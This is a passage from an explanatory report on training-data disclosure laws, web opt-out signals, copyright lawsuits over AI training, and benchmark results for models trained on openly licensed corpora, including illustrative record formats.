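California requires two items that the EU does not, the date a dataset was first used and a direct statement of whether it includes copyrighted material. But it sets no threshold above which a developer must name a dataset, and it requires neither a list of domains nor a standard form. The law also sets no penalty of its own. Companies have interpreted it loosely. OpenAI's summary, for example, uses broad categories.

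xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, largely because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires companies that provide high-impact AI systems to be able to explain in outline what data went into them, as far as this is technically feasible. The TRAIN Act, a US bill introduced in the Senate in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners who suspect a developer of using their work obtain a subpoena for its training records.

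### Computing a summary from the records

A developer with good records could generate most of both summaries with a few short programs. The table lists the fields it would need.

| Item | EU | California | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Range for each kind | Number of data points, ranges allowed | `token_count`, added up |
| Large public datasets | Names above 3% | Sources or owners | `source`, `token_count` |
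| Most-scraped domains | Top 10% | Not required | `url`, size of the text |
| Period of collection | Months for crawled data | Required | `added`, capture date |
| Languages | Description | Not required | `language` |
| Copyright status | Not required for each dataset | Required | `license`, `license_method` |
| Licences bought | Yes or no | Yes or no | `license`, `source` |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models | Yes or no | Name of the generating model |
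| Opt-outs | Description of measures | Not required | Saved preference signals |
| Cleaning and illegal content | Description | Cleaning and its purpose | `extractor`, plus a log of deleted documents |
| First use in development | Not required | Required | None; the training log |

The journalist who wrote the ferry article would learn much less from the finished summary than from the records. Here is how far OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra would get them:

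| Journalist's question | Answer from the summary | Field that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is my article in the training data? | Possibly, since Common Crawl is | `text`, `url` |
| Was it the newspaper's copy or the aggregator's? | Unknown | List of copies |
| When did the crawler copy it? | At some point in 13 years | Capture date |
| Which licence did the developer think it had? | Unknown | `license`, `license_method` |
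| Had the newspaper refused by then? | Unknown; OpenAI describes only its general policy | Saved preference signals |
| How often did the model train on it? | Unknown | Training weight |

### Trade secrets, burden and the right to know

Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Developers argue that a model's quality depends partly on the choice and mixture of sources, which a competitor could copy from a detailed summary. The Commission accepted much of this argument and does not require developers to reveal the exact mixture. It requires the least detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know about their own contracts.

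Rights holders argue that they cannot enforce a right without knowing that somebody used their work. The European Commission gives this as a reason for the summary. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission adopted the categories the group had proposed but required less detail, with broad ranges instead of exact sizes. AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

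The secrecy argument is strong for filters and sampling weights. It is much weaker for the list of domains, which ranks sites by how much the developer scraped but doesn't show how heavily it trained on them. Site owners can also see visits from accurately identified crawlers in their server logs. A complete list would still save competitors some work by putting thousands of such facts in one place.

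The work of disclosure depends on what records the developer kept. If each document's record includes its web address, ranking the domains takes a single counting job, so small companies' exemption from providing a full list saves them little work. A developer that discarded the addresses would have to match its text against the original crawls, which is a much larger job. The law allows for missing information only for models from before August 2025.

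### Preference signals

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement about whether AI developers may use a site's content. The most common is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site. A newspaper might publish this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

A crawler is meant to follow the group of lines that names it or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk, but nothing forces it to. Here OpenAI's crawler may copy nothing, Common Crawl's may copy everything outside the archive, and all others may copy the whole site.

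Site owners devised robots.txt in the 1990s to keep crawlers away from pages, so it is a poor way to refuse training. The owner has to know each crawler's name in advance. A site that blocks Common Crawl to avoid AI training is also left out of an archive that researchers use for other purposes. The file covers only one site, so the newspaper's refusal does not apply to the aggregator's copy of the ferry article, and a journalist who does not run the site cannot use it to refuse.

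Many owners instead put their refusal in their terms of service, where they can distinguish use for search from use for training. However, a program may misread the prose.

In the EU, a refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not reserved this right. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 makes a separate exception for research organisations, which rights holders cannot opt out of. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, and they describe it in the third part of the template.

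A German case tested whether a refusal in ordinary prose is enough. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from an agency's site in 2021, although the site's terms prohibited automated programs. A Hamburg court rejected the claim in 2024 under the research exception. The appeal court agreed in December 2025, and added that the terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The same terms might count as machine-readable today, because language models can easily interpret them, so whether a prose refusal is enough depends on when the copy was made.

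OpenAI states that it also applies the robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public datasets such as Common Crawl, where those rules are available. This is useful because content from a site that blocked only GPTBot would otherwise reach OpenAI through Common Crawl. But OpenAI does not specify whether it uses the rules from the day of the crawl or the day of training.

Newer proposals separate permission to fetch a page from permission to train on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group called AI Preferences in 2025. The group's drafts from that year define a short list of terms for kinds of use. A site could add a preference such as `train-ai=n` to its robots.txt or to the HTTP headers of each page. A search engine could then index the page while a developer left it out of training. Creative Commons designed CC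 signals for creators who want to share their work on conditions such as credit.

### How much of the web refuses?

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains used in C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb. From 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt restrictions closed off at least 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of those from its most critical and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

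C4 dates from 2019, so these restrictions removed nothing from it. The restricted share is the part a developer could not collect again while respecting the owners' wishes. The loss is greatest for text from news sites and others that publish every day.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites whose robots.txt blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025, while only 9% of misinformation sites blocked any. These percentages are based on sites and the C4 figures on tokens, so they cannot be combined into one trend. They do suggest that a corpus that respects every refusal will lose reputable news faster than misinformation.

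### Recording a refusal

A record should make it possible to establish later which signals applied when somebody made the copy. The ferry article has two relevant dates, its capture on 21 April 2019 and the builder's download on 3 November 2025. The EU had adopted its copyright directive only four days before the capture, and member states had until June 2021 to put it into national law. The builder made a new copy in 2025, when the opt-out was in force, so the newspaper's wishes on the second date probably matter more in Europe. The record could store both (values invented):

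```
{
  "source": "web-crawl",
  "id": "a17",
  "url": "islandpost.example/2019/03/12/ferry",
  "signals": [
    {"date": "2019-04-21", "type": "robots.txt", "agent": "CCBot",
     "result": "allowed", "copy": "robots/2019-04/islandpost.txt"},
    {"date": "2025-11-03", "type": "robots.txt", "agent": "CCBot",
     "result": "disallowed", "copy": "robots/2025-11/islandpost.txt"},
    {"date": "2025-11-03", "type": "terms of service",
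     "result": "training forbidden", "copy": "terms/2025-11/islandpost.html"},
    {"date": "2025-11-03", "type": "HTTP header", "result": "none found"}
  ],
  "decision": "excluded: rights reserved on the collection date"
}
```

The saved copy matters more than the `result`, which is only the builder's interpretation of it. If a court later decides that a rule against one crawler counts as a refusal to all of them, the builder can reinterpret the saved copies with a new program. Each site needs only one copy per day, however many pages it has. "None found" is different from an empty field, which could mean that nobody looked.

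If the builder excludes the article, the marker it keeps in place of the text, as for a removed document, should include these signals.

### Why the source of a copy matters in court

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court treated books used for the same purpose differently depending on their source. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted the training, and he accepted the scanning because each scan replaced a paper copy the company owned. He did not accept the permanent library of pirated copies, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

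Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works, and agreed to destroy the downloaded files. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to date from before Anthropic's download or within three months after publication. The parties therefore needed an identifier and a collection date to decide who would be paid, and lawyers had to reconstruct the list of books from the catalogues of pirate libraries.

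Other courts have given the source of a copy less weight, or have decided on different grounds.

| Case | Court and date | What the developer copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | US, Delaware, February 2025 | Summaries of legal cases, to train a competing search tool | Not fair use |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | US, California, June 2025 | Books from pirate libraries, to train Llama | Fair use on the evidence presented |
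| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | UK, November 2025 | Photographs, to train an image generator | The model is not itself an infringing copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Germany, Munich, November 2025 | Song lyrics that the model could repeat | Lyrics memorised in the model infringe copyright |

In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training, whereas Alsup had judged them separately. The authors lost mainly because they had no good evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books, and Chhabria wrote that in many other cases such training would be unlawful. A separate claim about distribution remained open. Meta may have distributed the books as well as copying them, because it used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually also upload parts of it. To capture this, a record would have to give the method of download as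 well as the name of the pirate library.

The Munich court held that the text-and-data-mining exception covers copying for analysis but not the lasting storage of lyrics in a model. On that view, obtaining the lyrics lawfully would not have protected OpenAI. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. A developer that moves copies between countries should record where it made each one, because the location can determine which exception applies.

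## What is lost by using only open text, and what can be released otherwise?

A builder can avoid many of these disputes by using only public domain and openly licensed text, but gives up most of the web and nearly all modern books. To measure the effect on performance, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven multiple-choice tests, and the average of all seven. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in PIQA, the better of two ways to do a practical task.

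| Corpus | Licensing | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Mostly unlicensed web pages | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |
| OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus | Mostly unlicensed web pages | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
| Common Pile | Open | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | Mixed | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
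| Common Corpus | Open | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly open | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| KL3M | Mostly government documents | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |

Models trained on the Common Pile scored higher than those trained on the other open corpora on all seven tests. Models trained on FineWeb scored higher than the Common Pile models on five of the tests, including leads of about eight points on HellaSwag and PIQA. They tied on ARC and scored 0.4 points lower on MMLU. The MMLU difference means little, because each question has four possible answers and a model that guesses scores 25%.

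The comparison also slightly favours the Common Pile over the other open corpora. Its builders trained a small model on each of their sources, tested it on the same seven tests, and gave more weight to the sources that did better. They also included some collections of solved tasks. Without those, the average fell from 40.8 to 40.0 and the HellaSwag score from 39.9 to 37.6.

### The Comma models

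Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models of 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens from the Common Pile and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens, including Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. On the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. The row without code is calculated from the published scores.

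| Test | Llama 1 (1 trillion) | Comma (1 trillion) | Llama 2 (2 trillion) | Comma (2 trillion) | Qwen3 8B (36 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 57.2 |
| MMLU | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 94.5 |
| MBPP | 27.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
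| Average of all 11 tests | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| Average of the nine tests without code | 59.9 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 |

Comma has the higher average in both pairs, but only because of its lead in programming. On the other nine tests, the Llama models average one to one and a half points higher. A company that wanted a coding assistant might therefore lose nothing by using the open corpus, but one that wanted a model for everyday conversation would notice Llama's lead of 12 to 14 points on HellaSwag.

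The baselines date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since moved to far longer training runs. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and performs much better than both Comma models, especially in programming. Kandpal and colleagues include it only for reference, because nobody can separate the effect of its data from the effect of its longer training.

Open text is too scarce to match such a run. Filtering shrank the Common Pile from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or about 460 billion tokens. More than a third of what remained was patents, which gave poor results, so the team used only a quarter of them. To reach 1 trillion tokens, it repeated most of its better sources six times. For the 2-trillion-token run, it went through the same mixture twice, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times. That model scored seven points lower on ARC-Challenge than the one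 from the shorter run, although its average score was higher. The team thinks a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would do better.

### Later comparisons

The later controlled experiments used smaller models than Comma but more corpora. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora. They used only the English part of Common Corpus so that its other languages would not lower its scores on the English tests. Even so, at every model size, models trained on Common Corpus or the Common Pile's training mixture ranked below those trained on any curated corpus of mixed or unspecified licensing. This is the clearest evidence that conventional open corpora still produce weaker models.

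A third corpus in the experiment, MixtureVitae, did much better. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built it from 211 billion tokens of mostly permissively licensed text, to which they added a large amount of instructions, worked mathematics and reasoning, much of it model-generated. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 6% for the model trained on the Common Pile mixture and 2% or 3% for those trained on web corpora. In a shorter experiment, removing the instruction and mathematics data cut MixtureVitae's score from 47% to 3%, whereas removing the web text cut it only to 41%.

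In Nezhurina and colleagues' tests, MixtureVitae's average came close to FineWeb-Edu's, an educational selection from FineWeb. It caught up almost entirely because of two tests that reward instruction-like text. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 64% to 59%. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing alone does not predict performance, and that the mixture and filtering matter too.

MixtureVitae is not an open corpus by the Common Pile's rules, however. It contains model-generated text, which Kandpal and colleagues exclude, and includes some government web pages based on a fair use argument instead of a licence. It also draws on YouTube Commons, where many CC BY labels are false. Its results show that other material can make up for missing web text, but it remains unclear how far this would hold for a strictly open corpus.

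### Results in other languages

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in many languages, the larger model scored 79.7%, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. On two multilingual tests of common sense, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored 59.4% and 59.3%. The smaller model was last among four similar models on both of these tests. Models can evidently learn grammar well from old newspapers and legal texts, but these two learned little about what usually happens in daily life, a weakness Comma also showed on HellaSwag.

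The Danish evidence concerns a different question, whether a larger and more varied open corpus is better than a smaller one. Enevoldsen and colleagues trained models with Gemma 3's 1-billion-parameter design on Danish Dynaword and on its predecessor, Danish Gigaword, then measured the models' perplexity (lower is better) on six sets of held-out Danish text.

| Starting point | Dynaword, same size as Gigaword | Full Dynaword |
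|---|---|---|
| New model trained from scratch | 18% lower perplexity than with Gigaword | 26% lower |
| Google's trained Gemma model, trained further | 2.6% lower | 5.9% lower |

Four of the six test sets came from sources in Dynaword, which may favour it. On the two independent sets, the full corpus still lowered the new models' perplexity, by 20% on news from the broadcaster DR and by 13% on Wikipedia articles from 2025.

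The same results show the drawback of having so little text. The best new model, trained only on open Danish text, had a perplexity of 23.6 on the DR news. Google's model had 9.7 before extra Danish training and 8.9 after training on Dynaword. For a small language, open text therefore seems more useful for improving an existing model than for building one, but the improved model still depends on whatever Google trained the original on.

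### Which kinds of text are missing?

Much open text is open because of an institution's rules. US law puts federal documents in the public domain, and research funders often require open access. Few individuals attach an open licence to what they write, so open corpora are full of statutes, patents and scientific papers and contain little everyday prose. Scientific papers from a single collection make up 27% of the Comma training mixture, while openly licensed news articles make up 0.04%.

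After filtering, the Common Pile has 6.9 million pages from Common Crawl, one for every 490 in Dolma. Its check of whole domains excluded most small sites, where people write about their hobbies. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports had the most influence on HellaSwag scores. Danish Dynaword has a similar imbalance, with many legal documents and little social media.

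The modern books in open corpora are mostly academic works and textbooks. Nearly all novels, biographies and popular history from the past hundred years are still in copyright. Langlais and colleagues argue that old literature can partly fill the gap, and note that over 30% of the requests in a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations involved creative writing. They did not test whether a model trained on nineteenth-century fiction writes better stories.

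The shortage is worse outside English. The Common Pile is almost entirely English, and nearly 85% of the science collection in Common Corpus is English. Danish Dynaword had 4.8 billion tokens in version 1.2.7, while the Danish part of FineWeb has about 26 billion. German is better supplied, since *The German Commons* (2025) describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed text. But it reports that earlier open German corpora were scattered and much smaller than web-scraped ones.

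### The open data paradox

Langlais and colleagues argue that much more open text exists than corpus builders have collected. They call this the open data paradox, in which the main sources of open content are hard to find online and even rarer in the leading training corpora. Among the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names overlap with Common Corpus. A crawler that visits a scientific archive usually saves the web page with the abstract but misses the paper itself, which is in a PDF. Library collections are often behind search forms or in large downloads that a crawler never requests.

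This is a good explanation for the lack of science, government documents and old newspapers, and builders can address it by approaching the institutions directly. It doesn't explain the lack of blogs and modern novels, which are easy to find but whose authors haven't given permission.

Common Corpus has grown by about 13% since its release, which is slow compared with commercial corpora. Pleias' *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024) gives 2.003 trillion tokens, and Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* gives over 2.267 trillion after a later update. The new material comes from countries including China, Japan, Korea, Brazil and India. The corpus now has more than 1 billion tokens in each of 33 languages, but the eight languages with more than 10 billion are all European, including Latin.

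New works should also help. About half of the Common Pile by size, before filtering, dates from 2020 or later. Code makes up almost two thirds of the unfiltered corpus, so much of the recent growth is probably code.

### Do old books make a model biased?

Open corpora contain many books from before 1929 because their copyright has expired. Authors and publishers at that time commonly expressed contempt for women, colonised peoples and religious minorities, and a model trained on these books may repeat such views. Song and colleagues similarly warn that their Korean corpus contains gender, religious, class and regional discrimination.

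The risk depends on how much old text is in a model's training data. Collections of mostly old books make up about 2% of the Comma training mixture. The proportion is far higher in Common Corpus, more than half of which is in the public domain, although the public-domain portion also includes recent government documents.

Both teams filter for harmful language. Langlais and colleagues trained a classifier called Celadon on 2 million examples in several languages. Kandpal and colleagues used classifiers trained on modern online comments and did not apply them to Project Gutenberg. A classifier trained on such comments would probably catch slurs but miss a politely worded essay arguing that another race is inferior.

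Very little evidence exists on how training on old books affects a model's prejudice. The tests of Comma and the Common Corpus models cover knowledge, grammar, common sense and programming, but not prejudice. A direct experiment would train two models, one with the old books and one with an equal amount of newer text, and compare them on tests of bias. The experiment requires records with reliable creation dates.

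### When the text cannot be passed on

A builder who wants modern newspapers or books usually cannot publish the text, but can still publish information about it.

| What the builder releases | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Search it, train on it and share it | Needs permission for every document |
| Metadata and links | See which documents are included, and fetch those still online | Pages disappear or change |
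| Scripts that rebuild the corpus | Make a similar corpus | Two users get different results |
| Amounts for each source | See the mixture, and perhaps buy the same data | Nobody can look for a particular document |

The Open Korean Historical Corpus combines the first two options. Song and colleagues publish the full text of documents from before 1963, which make up 41.9% of its 17.7 million documents and 2.1 billion of its 5.1 billion tokens. For later articles and modern translations, they give only the title, metadata and a link to the original. They do the same for about 210,000 North Korean documents, which are in copyright and also fall under South Korea's National Security Act. Researchers can therefore count and find the corpus's newspaper articles from 1975, but must read them on the newspaper archive's site.

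The collection has a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, so it does not meet the Open Definition, although its authors call it openly licensed. A company could still get the public domain texts from the original archives.

For web pages, a builder can make links more durable by pointing to a crawl archive. If the ferry article cannot go into an open corpus, its record could look like this (values invented):

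```
{
  "source": "web-crawl",
  "id": "a17",
  "title": "Island ferry stops",
  "url": "islandpost.example/2019/03/12/ferry",
  "captured": "2019-04-21",
  "crawl_file": "2019-18/part-0412.warc.gz, entry 9931",
  "extractor": "page-to-text 1.4",
  "hash": "91c4",
  "license": "all rights reserved"
}
```

A user with a legal basis for copying the article can fetch the archived page, run the same version of the extraction program and compare hashes. If they match, the user has exactly the text the builder had. This works even if the newspaper has since rewritten the page, but it fails if Common Crawl withdraws the file, as it did with the *New York Times*.

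Scripts are more useful when they come with exact versions of their sources. Enevoldsen and colleagues require enough documentation and code to produce a "substantially similar" dataset. This standard is sensible for a source such as Wikipedia, which changes every day, but too loose for a researcher who needs to know whether a particular article was included.

### Accounting for a purchased source

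Soofi S is a German–English model with 30 billion parameters, built by a consortium with funding from the German government. Its developers bought access to Genios, a set of 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives with 193 million articles from 2010 to 2025. Open corpora lack this kind of recent journalism. The contract does not let the developers publish the articles, so they release statistics instead.

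*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* lists each source's size, how many times the developers repeated it and its resulting share of the training mixture. The tables also include sources that the developers considered but left out. The Genios archives provide 1.3% of the mixture for the first phase of training, or about 300 billion tokens after repetition. They contain 57.6 billion words, so the developers must have used them several times.

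For the first two phases, the figures for individual sources are estimates, although the developers describe this accounting as exact. The figures come from the datasets' public descriptions, and the datasets' creators counted tokens in different ways. The first-phase mixture adds up to about 23 trillion tokens, of which the model saw about 20 trillion. The figures show that the newspapers made up roughly 1% of the first phase, but not exactly how many of their tokens the model saw.

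This is still more than the EU template requires for licensed data. A journalist whose newspaper is in Genios cannot tell from the statistics whether a particular article is included. The developers could publish a list of article identifiers and hashes, if the contract allows it.

The report does not measure how much the newspapers improved the model. Soofi S scored 5.9 points higher on average in German than Apertus 70B, the next best of the fully open models, but the Soofi S developers had also added translated, synthetic and web text in German.

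### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must release the model's weights and the code used to train and run it, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. The developer does not have to release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This means:

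- describing all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, with its origin, selection and processing
- listing the publicly available data and where to get it
- listing the data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it

Soofi S can meet these requirements despite its Genios data, because the definition allows developers to document data without sharing it. A rule that required sharing all the data would exclude models trained on medical records, which privacy law may forbid anyone to publish, and models trained under a copyright exception that does not cover redistribution.

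The objection to releasing only a description of the data is that nobody can search a description for a leaked test question or a planted document, and a skilled person without the texts may not be able to build an equivalent system. This objection is weaker for Genios, which a competitor could in principle also license, than for private data such as a company's customer conversations, which no outsider can get.

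Some builders therefore use a stricter standard. Stasenko and Langlais, in *Announcing Common Corpus*, call a corpus open only if all its data is accessible and under permissive licences. Langlais and colleagues similarly cite the Open Source AI Definition and write that models must be trained on data free of copyright and other legal limits to achieve the openness it describes, though the definition itself does not require this.

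A proposal for a European definition would require developers to use only training data that others may redistribute. The developers of Soofi S acknowledge that their model would not meet it, but name Genios as the only obstacle and say that others could rebuild about 99% of the mixture. They are treating all data that can be downloaded as if it may also be redistributed. Half of the first-phase mixture is English web text, mostly from corpora that NVIDIA built from Common Crawl. The licences on those corpora apply to the collections and do not cover the pages themselves. If the European rule applied to the licence of each document, much of that text would also fail.
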